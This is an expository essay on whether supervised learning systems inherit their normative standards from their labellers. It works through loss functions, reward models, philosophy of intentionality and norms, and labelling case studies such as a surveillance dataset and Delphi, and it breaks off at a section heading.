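# Whether learned systems inherit their normative standards from the people who supervise them

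## What supervised training takes from outside the system

Supervised training is a common way to build a computer system that sorts, predicts or translates without anyone writing down the rules. Engineers collect examples, label each one with the output they want, and adjust the system until its outputs come close to those labels. They use this process to build image classifiers and spam filters, and a closely related one to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

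To call a trained system's output correct or incorrect, people need a standard that determines what counts as right or wrong, better or worse. Philosophers have long asked where the standards that apply to people, animals and bodily organs come from. The question arises again for a trained system because someone else chose the outputs that training counted as right. The system's standard may be borrowed from that person, or it may belong to the system even though it came from outside. The system may also be in much the same position as anyone who grew up under a community's rules. Choosing between these views requires a fairly exact account of what training takes from outside.

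### Examples, labels and loss

Supervised training starts with a training set, a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each x is an example input, such as a photograph, and each y is a label, the output that training treats as right for that input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the word "supervised" refers to the people who provide the labelled examples. Here, "supervisor" means whoever or whatever provides them.

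The system is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a photograph as brightness values, 120,000 of them for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, and turns them into a probability for each category. Its weights start out random, so at first the probabilities are no better than guesses.

Improving them requires a measure of how bad they are. "But who is to say what constitutes an improvement?" asks *Dive into Deep Learning*, and in practice the answer is a formula that engineers pick, the loss. The usual one for sorting things into categories is cross-entropy. For a single example it is

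L = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the label. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0; as the probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit. A procedure called gradient descent then brings the loss down. It works out, for each weight w, which way the loss would move if w changed slightly, and shifts w a small step in the direction that lowers it:

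w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the cycle for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 1,000 categories. The network receives an image and produces its probabilities, the correct label arrives, and the algorithm adjusts the weights. Then comes the next image. Over many rounds the network becomes more likely to give the highest probability to the correct label.

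A network that classifies mushrooms as "edible" or "poisonous" might give probability 0.9 to "edible" for some photograph. If the photograph is labelled "edible", the loss is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If it is labelled "poisonous", the loss is −ln(0.1), about 2.30, because the network gave that label a probability of only 0.1. The photograph, the weights and the output are the same in both cases, so the label alone determines whether training treats the output as an error.

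The label also determines the direction of the correction. Networks of this kind typically compute a score z and convert it into a probability that the item is edible, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 if the label is "edible" and p if the label is "poisonous". When p is 0.9, these slopes are −0.1 and +0.9, so the same output is adjusted either slightly further towards "edible" or nine times as strongly away from it.

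### What people choose

Labels are the most obvious import, but engineers settle a good deal else before and during training. Mushroom recognition happens to be a busy field, and it supplies real examples. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024), in *FungiTastic*, assembled a public dataset of about 350,000 observations of fungi. Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, entered a competition that used similar Danish data. Between them they had to choose:

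- Which inputs to include. Picek and colleagues used records that people had submitted to the Atlas of Danish Fungi. Most of the photographs therefore come from Denmark, with a tilt towards places that collectors visit often and species that they favour.
- How to describe the inputs. Chiu and colleagues trained their classifier on numerical summaries of the photographs, which another network had computed. They also tried adding details such as the habitat and the date, and in small-scale trials this raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.
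- The set of categories. Picek and colleagues record toxicity as a yes-or-no matter and put all non-edible species under "poisonous", on the ground that those can make people seriously ill as well. Species without a single training example share the category "unknown".
- The labels themselves. Experts on fungi named the species in the Danish records. *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms* (2022) describes a much smaller Chinese dataset, for which the researchers relied on a health-ministry checklist of edible fungi and a published list of poisonous ones.
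- The loss. Chiu and colleagues added a term for mistakes about toxicity to the loss for mistakes about species, and gave it a weight of 0.1. In their trials, merely weighting the species differently in the loss lifted accuracy from 49.3 to 65.5 percent.
- The test set, meaning examples that engineers hold back in order to see how the network does on inputs it has not met. Picek and colleagues assign records up to the end of 2021 to training and those from 2023 to testing. They also offer a second test set of 2,041 observations with species names from DNA sequencing, so the authority behind the test can differ from the authority behind the training labels.
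- When to stop. Chiu and colleagues ran 20 to 50 passes through the data in each experiment and saved the two versions that performed best. A different stopping point would have left them with different weights, and so with different answers to some photographs.

A later section covers how people make these choices, and how well. The choices on the list strongly influence the result but don't specify it. Engineers pick the type of network and the size of the steps, and the calculation then adjusts the weights from a random start. Nobody chooses the final value of each weight or tells the network which features of cap or stem to rely on.

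### The forager's photographs

Suppose a forager labels 1,000 photographs of mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous" and gets 970 right. The other 30 are the set's only photographs of a poisonous species that he mistakes for an edible one, so he labels them all "edible". Engineers train a network on the 1,000 pairs until it reproduces the labels. Then someone gives it a new photograph of the same species, and it outputs "edible".

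Whether this answer is correct depends on the standard, and there are at least four candidates.

| Standard | What settles correctness | Verdict on "edible" |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | The outputs paired with the training examples, carried over to new photographs of the same kind | Correct |
| The forager's judgement | What he would say if he saw the new photograph | Correct |
| What the forager was trying to record | Whether the mushroom is safe to eat, supposing that this was his aim | Incorrect |
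| The facts about the mushroom | Whether it poisons people who eat it | Incorrect |

The four standards are distinct even though their verdicts come in pairs, as small changes to the story show. If the forager's hand had slipped while he was typing a label, the label would differ from his judgement. If he takes a course next spring and learns to recognise the dangerous species, his judgement will change but the file of labels will stay the same.

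A label can also match his aim and still be false. He might have been trying to record what an official checklist permits, as the researchers with the Chinese dataset in effect did, and a checklist can be out of date. Picek and colleagues use "poisonous" for all non-edible species, so if a species is merely too tough to chew, the label is correct by their convention but toxicologically false.

The labels are also the least straightforward of the four to apply, because the new photograph has no label. To judge the answer correct by the labels, one has to extend them from the 30 old photographs to the new one, and there may be more than one way to do that.

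Only the labels enter the loss. If the species had been harmless all along and the forager had typed the same 1,000 labels, training from the same random start would have produced the same network. Changing the 30 labels to "poisonous" would change the weights, whatever the mushroom does to people. The forager's judgement, his aim and the facts about the mushroom can affect this network only through what he typed or through some other choice on the list above. The argument that learned standards are borrowed starts from this point.

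Textbook definitions tend to obscure the difference between matching the labels and being correct. Butlin quotes one from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, in which an unknown function f generates the labels and the task is to find a function that approximates "the true function f". In the forager's case, f is the forager's own labelling, including the mistake. By that definition, the network has learned to classify the poisonous species correctly. Calling 30 of the labels wrong requires a standard other than the labels themselves.

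The choice of standard can make a large difference to a network's score. On the 1,000 photographs, a network that reproduces every label is 100 percent accurate by the labels and 97 percent accurate by the facts. Picek and colleagues also propose a score that gives a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for the opposite mistake. The network's average penalty per photograph is 0 by the labels but 30 × 100 / 1,000, or 3, by the facts. A network that answered "poisonous" to every photograph would do better by the facts, with an average penalty below 1.

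### What the feedback contains in other kinds of training

Language models are first trained to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of a word). The word that actually follows in the text is the label, so no one has to write labels separately. Butlin calls this "self-supervised" learning but considers it very similar to supervised learning, because the feedback still specifies the correct output for the input. The correct output is whatever the writer put next. If the forager has posted online that his favourite species is "edible", then "edible" is the label at that point in his text.

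In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went but doesn't specify what the learner should have done. A chess program may receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of a long game, with no indication of which moves were responsible. Butlin adds that, unlike in supervised learning, the learner's actions affect what it encounters next. A move in a game changes the position the program faces afterwards, whereas an image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. A move may therefore be worth making even if it earns no immediate reward. A mushroom-picking robot's reward could depend on whether the diners are well the next morning. The mushrooms themselves would then affect the feedback without a forager labelling them, though someone would still have decided that the reward should depend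 on the diners' health.

Human feedback training mixes these ingredients. It starts from a language model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual order. Engineers first continue next-word training on texts in question-and-answer form. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, and finally use its scores as rewards for the language model. The preferences generally come from comparisons: as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, an annotator sees two answers to the same query and picks the better one. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score r and the rejected one a score r′, the standard loss is

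L = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′))].

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same two scores would give a loss of about 2.13. This repeats the mushroom example, with the label "better than that one" in place of "edible". Only the difference between the scores matters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, so annotators need not agree on an absolute scale, and two bad answers yield as clear a label as two good ones.

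### How much of current AI is supervised

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in an unpublished draft, *The New Associationism* (2026), that supervised training is the central method of training learned systems. If he is right, its peculiarities matter more than they would if it were one method among many. He says that learning is driven by a target against which to score the system's current guess, and that the target need not come from a human annotator. Next-word prediction fits this description, and so does the dominant way of generating images, in which engineers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise, which serves as the label.

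Game-playing is further off, since winning or losing is such thin feedback. Here Rothschild points to temporal difference learning, which trains a system to predict how promising its present position is. In the version that Butlin describes, Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves that estimate towards

R + γ Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the situation that comes next. The second quantity does the work of a label for the first.

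One can describe almost any learning as supervised if one is loose about what counts as a target. Rothschild grants that, as a claim about what is possible in principle, the point would be "weak and uninformative". His claim is that a surprising range of problems turned out to have versions that networks can actually solve this way. As an exception, he notes that general-purpose networks fail to recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without special help. He also quotes a dissenter, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, who said in 2025 that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees that there are no labelled training sets in nature, but replies that brains may construct their own targets, for instance by predicting the next moment of experience and correcting the prediction when that moment arrives.

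The case seems good as far as the form of the feedback goes, but it does not show that people supply the feedback, which is what matters for deciding whose standards the system has. The forager typed his labels one by one, whereas most writers of the texts in a language model's training set did not know they were providing labels. The noise in a picture comes from a random number generator, although engineers chose the pictures and the task. In temporal difference learning, the target is partly the system's own estimate, and only the reward R has to come from outside.

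## The argument that learned standards are borrowed

The forager's network calls a poisonous species "edible" because he typed "edible" under 30 photographs. It is tempting to conclude that the network has no standards of its own and only borrows his. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. An output is correct or incorrect only by some standard.
2. In supervised training, the chosen inputs and labels fix that standard.
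3. The choice of inputs and labels depends on factors outside the system.
4. A standard that depends on factors outside a system is not the system's own.

Therefore, a learned system's standards are not its own.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because an output can't be assessed without a standard. Premise 2 is less secure, because a finite list of examples may leave open what counts as right for a new photograph. This section grants the premise, and a later one takes up the doubt. Premise 3 is plainly true of the forager, whose labels depended on what he knew about mushrooms. We can't tell whether premise 4 is true until we know what "depends on" means, even though the premise sounds obvious.

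### Origin, constitution and authority

Suppose a new chess club copies its rules from an older club. The rules apply at the new club because its members adopted them, and only those members may change them. They would stay in force even if the older club closed. A local branch of a national federation might have an identical rulebook, but its rules apply because the federation issued them, and the federation may amend them without asking the branch.

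A standard can therefore depend on outside factors for its origin (where it came from), its constitution (what makes it hold now) or its authority (who may revise it). The new club's rules depend on outsiders only for their origin, while the branch's rules depend on them in all three ways.

David Papineau separates the first two in his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a symposium with Julia Tanney. Learning a language shapes what a person can perceive and infer, so it has a developmental influence on her thoughts. Her concept of arthritis depends on her language community in a further way, because it would change if the community changed while she stayed exactly as she is. We can therefore test for constitution by keeping the system the same, varying the outside factor, and seeing whether the standard changes.

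If "depends on" refers to origin, premise 4 is false of the new chess club. It would also imply that nearly every standard people learn from one another is not their own; a later section discusses this objection. If "depends on" refers to constitution, the premise is more plausible but still doubtful. Doctors' usage helps determine when the woman has applied "arthritis" correctly, so she isn't the only one who settles what the word covers, yet most people would call the concept hers.

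Premise 4 is most convincing when it refers to authority. If the federation may rewrite the rules at will, the branch's members have some reason to say that the rules aren't really theirs. But premise 3 must then refer to authority too, or the argument uses the same words in two senses. The engineers' choice of labels last year is a fact about the standard's origin, while whether they may change the standard today depends on who owns the network and what their contracts allow. An owner who may retrain a spam filter may equally rewrite one that a programmer coded by hand. So on the reading that best supports premise 4, supervised training is irrelevant to the argument.

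Whether a network's answer "edible" is true also depends on something outside the network, the chemistry of the mushroom. This dependence concerns whether the answer meets the standard of truth, and it gives no reason to think that the standard belongs to someone else.

### Dead supervisors, identical weights and a thermostat

Suppose that everyone who labelled the photographs dies and a technician deletes the labels. The network still classifies as before, and the origin of its standard hasn't changed. But the authority to revise that standard passes to whoever now owns the network, or to nobody.

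It is harder to judge what constitutes the standard once the supervisors have died. If the standard held because they continued to want the network to match their labels, it ended when they died. If it held because training had in fact used those labels, it still holds, though no one can look them up. A will resembles the second case, since it governs an estate after its writer has died and can no longer change it. In either case, the deaths do not make the standard the network's own, because a standard that nobody outside the network may revise could belong to no one.

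Different sets of labels can also produce identical weights. Take a system with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w, and let the loss be the sum of the squared gaps between outputs and labels. The weight that makes this loss smallest is

w = Σxy / Σx²,

where the sums run over the training examples. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2. With the labels 1 and 2, the best weight is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 5/5 = 1. With the labels 3 and 1, it is (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²), which is again 1. Both systems turn 1 into 1 and 2 into 2. By its own labels the first is flawless, while the second is off by 2 on one input and by 1 on the other. Someone who received only the weight couldn't tell which system it was.

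This helps the argument because, if the labels fix the standard, two systems can be the same inside and have different standards, just as the woman could stay the same while her concept of arthritis changed. The standards would then depend on outside factors for what they are, as well as for how they arose. Someone could reply that systems that are the same inside must have the same standards, but they would have to give up premise 2.

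When a thermostat's owner turns the dial to 20 degrees, the setting comes from her, but the position of the dial, which is part of the device, keeps it in force. The heating will still go off at 20 degrees if she forgets what she chose. If the sensor drifts and the heating stops at 18, the thermostat has failed by its own setting. Yet hardly anyone would say that 20 degrees is the thermostat's standard in the way that punctuality can be a person's.

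The thermostat seems to have no standard of its own because it can't take a position on its setting, such as relying on it for a reason or rejecting it. The owner's authority to turn the dial doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the thermostat would seem no closer to having its own standard if she glued the dial in place and gave up any right to move it. Premise 4 gives the right verdict on the thermostat, but outside dependence doesn't explain that verdict.

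### Original and derived meaning

The idea of borrowing appeared earlier in the philosophy of meaning, where "intentionality" is the property of being about something. As Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality*, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A thing's intentionality is derived, or borrowed, if it comes from an interpreter or user, and original if it does not.

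Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, sets out the objection that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, which means that, like smoke signals and writing, they have meaning because people give it to them. In his example, a system prints strings of digits and signs, and one string begins "7401". One code translates this as "1 × 4 =" and another as "9 − 6 =". The shapes of the symbols favour neither code, but the second makes the system's finished strings true equations, so a person who uses it can predict that the next symbol will be the one for "three". Haugeland takes this to show that the choice of an interpretation need not be arbitrary, even when the symbols don't determine it.

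Similarly, the mushroom network produces two numbers, and the first stands for "edible" only because the engineers paired that position with that word. They could swap the words without changing the network's weights.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) is the best-known attack on machine intentionality. Searle argues that running a program is never enough for intentionality, because a person could carry out every step of the program and still lack the intentionality in question. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He concludes that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain. His argument does not depend on the machine having been made by someone else. If engineers built something with those powers, Searle would have no reason, on his own principles, to call its intentionality borrowed just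 because they had built it.

The argument from origin is nevertheless common. The textbook chapter *Artefacts* suggests that Searle's illustration seems plausible partly because we think of computers as coming from us and infer that their properties must derive from our purposes. That inference is weak because, as with the chess club, a thing can come from someone without continuing to depend on them.

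Horst (2012), in *Symbols, Computation*, finds an ambiguity in the word "derived". It may mean that mental states cause symbols to have a property that mental states also have. Or it may mean that "meaningful" has a different, dependent sense when applied to symbols, as "healthy" does when applied to food. Food is healthy if it contributes to the health of the people who eat it. Someone who accepted that broccoli is good for the body but still asked why it is healthy would be confused, because being good for the body is all that "healthy" means here. If "meaningful" works the same way, calling a computer's symbols meaningful is an indirect statement about its users.

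Horst considers the causal version inconclusive. Searle and others have shown that familiar symbols such as speech, writing and computer code get their meaning from people, but not that every possible symbol must. The philosopher Jerry Fodor could therefore hold that meaning originates in symbols in the brain, and that thoughts and words get theirs from these symbols. If meaning can pass from one thing to another, Daniel Dennett sees no reason to assume that it starts with our mental states, and suggests that it might go back to our genes. Horst doubts that genes can mean anything, but accepts that the causal objection alone doesn't establish where meaning must start. He thinks the dependent-sense version would be more damaging, although nobody had worked it out in full.

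This argument about meanings applies only partly to standards. An answer can be false only if it means something, so if the network borrows the meaning of "edible" from its engineers, its answer is false partly because of them. Whether an output matches its label, however, doesn't depend on the output meaning anything to anyone, because the loss just compares numbers with the label.

Original meaning doesn't guarantee ownership of a standard either. An examiner who marks essays by her board's scheme understands the scheme, and her understanding is as original as anyone's, but the scheme is still the board's. She may privately think it is a bad one.

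The comparison also shows that premise 4 is too broad. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models could have "intrinsic" meaning, which doesn't depend on outside interpreters. They base this on causal links between a system's internal states and the world, and on a history of selection or learning that allows those states to be wrong. (A later section examines standards that come from such a history.) They don't claim that the models understand anything.

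Whether or not they are right about language models, their conditions include much that is outside the system. On their account, a meaning can be original even though it depends on the world and on the past, as long as it doesn't depend on an interpreter. A defender of the argument could narrow premise 4 to match, so that a standard isn't the system's own if it depends on someone's interpretation or use. That is more plausible, but to support premise 3 the defender would then have to show that the standard still depends on what someone takes the outputs to mean or wants them for, and not just that the labels came from outside.

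### Being incorrect and failing to do what one ought

So far, "standard" has meant whatever makes an output correct or incorrect. A norm is a standard that someone ought to meet. An incorrect answer fails to meet a standard, but this doesn't settle whether the network ought to have met it.

Papineau thinks that no such "ought" follows from incorrectness alone. He treats truth as a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. People ought to tune a car well if they want it to go fast, and they ought to form beliefs carefully if they want the truth or if it matters morally that they get it. In his view, all the oughts of judgement derive from these personal or moral ends. He imagines an elderly man who avoids any evidence about his probability of developing cancer because he suspects that knowing it would upset him. The man's cheerful belief may well be false, but if he doesn't want the truth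 and nobody is harmed, Papineau can't see that he is doing anything wrong.

Papineau's opponents, among them John McDowell and Robert Brandom, build norms into their account of what it is to have a belief with a particular content. They can reply that the man breaks a special norm of judgement, distinct from moral and personal ones, and Papineau concedes that his example won't move them. He challenges them to say where this norm comes from and why anyone should heed it. He adds that animals and infants seem to have beliefs although they follow no norms of judgement. His own position works only if one can explain what beliefs are about without mentioning norms. He favours an explanation in terms of natural selection, but denies that selection creates obligations. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, he observes, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to use them that way.

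The disagreement affects how much the argument about learned systems can prove. If Papineau is right, the labels can make an answer incorrect without putting the network under any obligation. The obligations fall on people; the forager ought to have consulted an expert, because someone might eat the mushroom. In that case, the network borrows a measure, like the marks on a ruler. If his opponents are right, a system subject to no norms makes no judgements, and "edible" on the screen is not a judgement about the mushroom until a person reads it as one. A proof that all of a network's norms were borrowed would then cast doubt on whether it judges anything.

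### Whether an artefact can be subject to a norm

People say that a watch ought to keep time and a new car ought to start, as though artefacts had obligations. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends this way of talking against normative realists, who hold that norms consist in reasons for action and that these reasons are facts independent of anyone's psychology. Joseph Raz holds that every norm applies to persons and requires them to act. Jonathan Dancy treats reasons as facts that favour one action over another. On his account, "a knife ought to be sharp" isn't normative unless it favours some action, for example by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives. Since pens and cars have no reasons, neither philosopher can allow that they are subject to norms.

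A realist might explain the talk away by saying that "ought" here expresses an expectation. Vaesen replies with two examples. A dropped pen that fails to fall defies expectation, but nobody calls it a bad pen, as they would if it didn't write. And a driver who finds that her headlights have been on all night may say that the car ought to start while fully expecting it not to.

Alternatively, the realist might say that "the car ought to start" is really a demand on the car's maker. Vaesen's example here is an old car that no longer starts because its parts have worn out. It is a poor means of transport, but the manufacturer did everything the technology of the day allowed. A learned system can also fail through nobody's fault. If careful experts label a species "edible" on the best evidence available, and new research later shows that it causes slow liver damage, a network trained on their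 labels gives wrong answers.

Vaesen's positive proposal uses Philip Pettit's example of an adding machine. If a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to display 11 when given 7 and 4. Similarly, the forager's network ought to answer "poisonous" for the dangerous species if it is to count as a guide to safe eating, but "edible" if it is to count as a model of the forager's habits, which a psychologist might want. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people want the network for.

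A realist can accept all of this as an account of good and bad artefacts and still deny that any demand applies to the machine itself. Papineau makes a point about human beings, which he credits to John Broome, that supports the realist. Suppose a person wants his car to go fast, and tuning is necessary for that. It follows only that he ought to tune it if he wants it to go fast, not that he ought to tune it without qualification. Similarly, the conditional claim about the adder doesn't imply that the machine ought to do anything unconditionally. Vaesen allows that his arguments may not be decisive. He defends norms for artefacts mainly because they help to make sense of engineering, and leaves open whether they are genuinely normative. His examples are strong evidence that artefacts can be incorrect apart from any fault in their makers. They are weaker evidence that artefacts have obligations,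 and they give no support to the idea that an artefact's standard is its own.

### What it means to inherit a standard

A network might inherit its supervisors' standard in the sense of copying it, meaning that its outputs agree with the standard's verdicts. Anyone can check this by counting how often the two agree. The forager's network matched his labels on all 1,000 photographs.

A learned system might also inherit the standard by being answerable to it, so that departures from it count as errors. A badly trained classifier that gets half its labels wrong is answerable to the labels even though it doesn't copy them. A system can also copy something without being answerable to it. A language model trained on the forager's posts may reproduce his misspelling of "chanterelle", but no one would count the correct spelling as a mistake.

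Holding a standard as one's own also requires responsibility. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland argues that responsibility defines human intelligence. He means the ability to decide between what one is told to do and what one ought to do, and to abandon a theory when observation contradicts it. The forager shows this ability if he learns that his favourite species is dangerous and throws out his old labels.

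Josefa Toribio divides errors along similar lines. Besides malfunction, she recognises "mindless misrepresentation", where a system works properly but no one can hold it responsible for getting something wrong, and "cognitive error", where someone can. The thermostat with the drifting sensor malfunctions. The forager makes a cognitive error if he could have looked more closely. His network seems to fall between these two cases, because every part works as training left it but its answer is still false.

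The argument from outside dependence has different force in each sense. Copying raises no issue of ownership. In the answerability sense, a network may well answer to a standard that outsiders supplied, but its errors can still be real errors. The argument doesn't establish that a network can't hold a standard as its own, because the premises concern where the standard comes from, while holding a standard depends on what the system can do with it.

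Haugeland made much the same point about meaning in *Semantic engines*. A book does not respond to what is written in it, which is one reason people attribute the statements to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when given counter-evidence, and he thought this would suggest that the opinions were the robot's own. A chatbot that withdraws an answer when a user produces better evidence does a little of this. It may do so because annotators preferred such answers during human feedback training, but that is again a fact about origin. If the chatbot gave way just as readily when the user was wrong, that would be stronger evidence that its opinions were not its own.

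## Where the examples and labels come from

Premise 3 holds that the choice of inputs and labels depends on factors outside the system. The forager is a simple case, because he typed every label himself. Few real training sets are labeled so simply. A single label may come from a script, a questionnaire, a vote among strangers, a police force or another network. The premise is true in all these cases, but the argument is supposed to show that learned standards are borrowed, and it isn't always clear from whom.

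### Engineers acting as intruders

From 2012 to 2015, companies, universities and public institutions worked together on a system to detect threatening behaviour automatically, with funding from the European Commission. They planned it around two Swedish sites, a nuclear power plant and a nuclear waste store. *Perspectives on algorithmic normativities* (Grosman and Reigeluth, 2019) describes how the engineers obtained their training examples.

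Real attacks on nuclear sites are rare, so the engineers could not rely on getting recordings of them. They read regulations, visited the sites and interviewed security workers, then wrote scenarios such as a jogger running near the plant, a boat approaching the waste store at speed or a truck driving at right angles to a fence. They met twice, for about a week each time, to act out the scenarios in front of cameras and other sensors. Grosman and Reigeluth recall engineers running awkwardly across an empty field strewn with cables, in a scene they place in Britain in June 2014. The engineers later went through the recordings frame by frame in their laboratories, circling moving bodies and labelling what they were doing. The labelled recordings served as the "ground truth", the engineering term for the answers people check a system's outputs against.

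The forager found a mushroom and then judged it, but in this project the script set the judgement first and the engineers made an example to fit it. A man who sprints towards a fence because the script casts him as an intruder doesn't intend to attack a power plant, and everyone in the field knows that. Yet "threatening" is the right label for him by the only standard used in training. The system could learn from such scenes how a group of engineers expected intruders to move, but its score on the ground truth doesn't measure whether real intruders move that way.

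Grosman and Reigeluth conclude that the engineers institute the norms and expect the machine to follow them. (They view recommender systems differently, as a later section discusses.) The engineers do seem to have had the final say, but some of the content of the norms came from other people. The security workers wanted few false alarms, because frequent interruptions would disrupt the surveillance the system was meant to help with. The engineers turned this wish into two counts, one of harmless behaviour classed as threatening and one of threats missed. If one version of the system misses 2 acted threats and raises 30 false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 3, the labels alone don't determine which is better. That depends on how much interruption the security workers will tolerate, or on the engineers' estimate of it.

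### The question put to the labellers

Engineers often pay strangers on the internet to label their examples, and have to decide what to ask them. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of question matters when the purpose is to detect broken rules.

The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each set listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each set, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers saw the three features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. The researchers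 counted a violation if a worker had ticked any feature. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each way.

The two procedures gave different results, although logically they should have matched. The share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs, and it was higher when workers had only been asked about features. For 11 of the 12 features, workers were less likely to find the feature present when they were judging a violation. The gap was widest in disputed cases. Among meals on which the features-only group disagreed substantially, up to 63 percent received significantly different labels under the two procedures.

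Such a gap can reverse a label. If 12 of 20 people call a dog large and the other eight tick no prohibited feature, 60 percent of the answers imply a violation. But if people are asked whether the same dog breaks the pet code, only 9 of 20 (45 percent) might say yes. An engineer who uses the majority answer would train a network to reject the dog in the first case and accept it in the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the workers who saw the rule judged differently because they knew more about the situation. In a third version of the experiment, people judged features but also learned the context, for instance that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. The gap remained. The researchers' preferred hypothesis is that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. This would predict the opposite effect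 for mushrooms, where wrongly calling one edible does the harm. A forager might readily name the species in a photograph but hesitate to say that his guests could eat it.

The difference carried over to networks trained on the labels. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested networks against people's direct verdicts on new examples, those trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to classify an example as a violation. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

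Two aspects of the design limit how far the exact figures apply to other datasets. The researchers chose objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in ordinary data. Workers also joined whichever group's batch of tasks was open, rather than being assigned at random, although the gap remained after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. Neither point explains the direction of the effect, which was the same in all four settings.

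In the forager's case, his judgement was one candidate for the standard. This experiment suggests that a labeller may not have a single judgement to record, because the answer depends partly on the question, which engineers write. For the feature labels, a worker judged that a dog was large without knowing of any rule, the researchers chose the rule without judging the dog, and the verdict "violation" went into training although no person had ever reached it. Whether that verdict is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as correct because automated judges are supposed to reproduce human judgement, but they leave open whether people judge better by settling the facts first.

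### Delphi and the wisdom of the crowd

The workers in these experiments also disagreed with one another, as labellers usually do. Engineers typically combine their answers into one. It is easy to see what this involves when the question is a moral one, and a system called Delphi became the best-known test of combining answers in this way.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Delphi, to judge any short description of a situation. It labelled "killing a bear" wrong but "killing a bear to save a child" okay. The training set, which they called a "moral textbook", held 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers. On examples held back from training, Delphi gave what they called the correct judgement 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a general language model.

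Delphi's developers also put it online, where it received more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. It rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to training models to make ethical judgments at all, not just to the embarrassing outputs. They mainly dispute the idea that pooling opinions can reveal what is right. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight may be close to the truth, because the ox has a weight and people's errors tend to cancel out. Moral questions, they argue, have no answer that can be checked independently,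 and majorities have been badly wrong before. Anti-Roma prejudice is still a majority view in parts of Europe, so a network trained on opinions collected there could learn it.

Much of Delphi's training data came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The labellers whose backgrounds were on record were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgements weren't moral ones. For example, Delphi's judgement that "it's bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy is sensible health advice.

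Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a descriptive model, meaning one that captures what people think without making claims about what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is giving a prescription, regardless of what its makers call it. Whatever the label on the website, people can use the same output as a forecast of opinion or as moral advice, much as they could use the mushroom network as a model of the forager's habits or as a guide to safe eating.

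*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, is more careful about the standard. It presents Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgements of US participants, mostly educated white crowdworkers, and now describes the 92.8 percent as the rate at which Delphi's outputs match their labels. The researchers concede that a system built this way will pick up its labellers' shared prejudices, and they suggest adding constraints from moral principles. They still defend learning from examples, arguing that it leaves less room for their own values than writing down rules would. This is fair for individual verdicts, but they chose which existing datasets to merge and how to turn them into questions and answers, and they acknowledge that some choices of this kind were unavoidable.

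Talat and colleagues add that crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but training recombines those judgements into verdicts the workers neither control nor know about. In the previous section's terms, the crowdworkers are part of the origin of Delphi's standard but have no authority over it.

### What a majority vote removes

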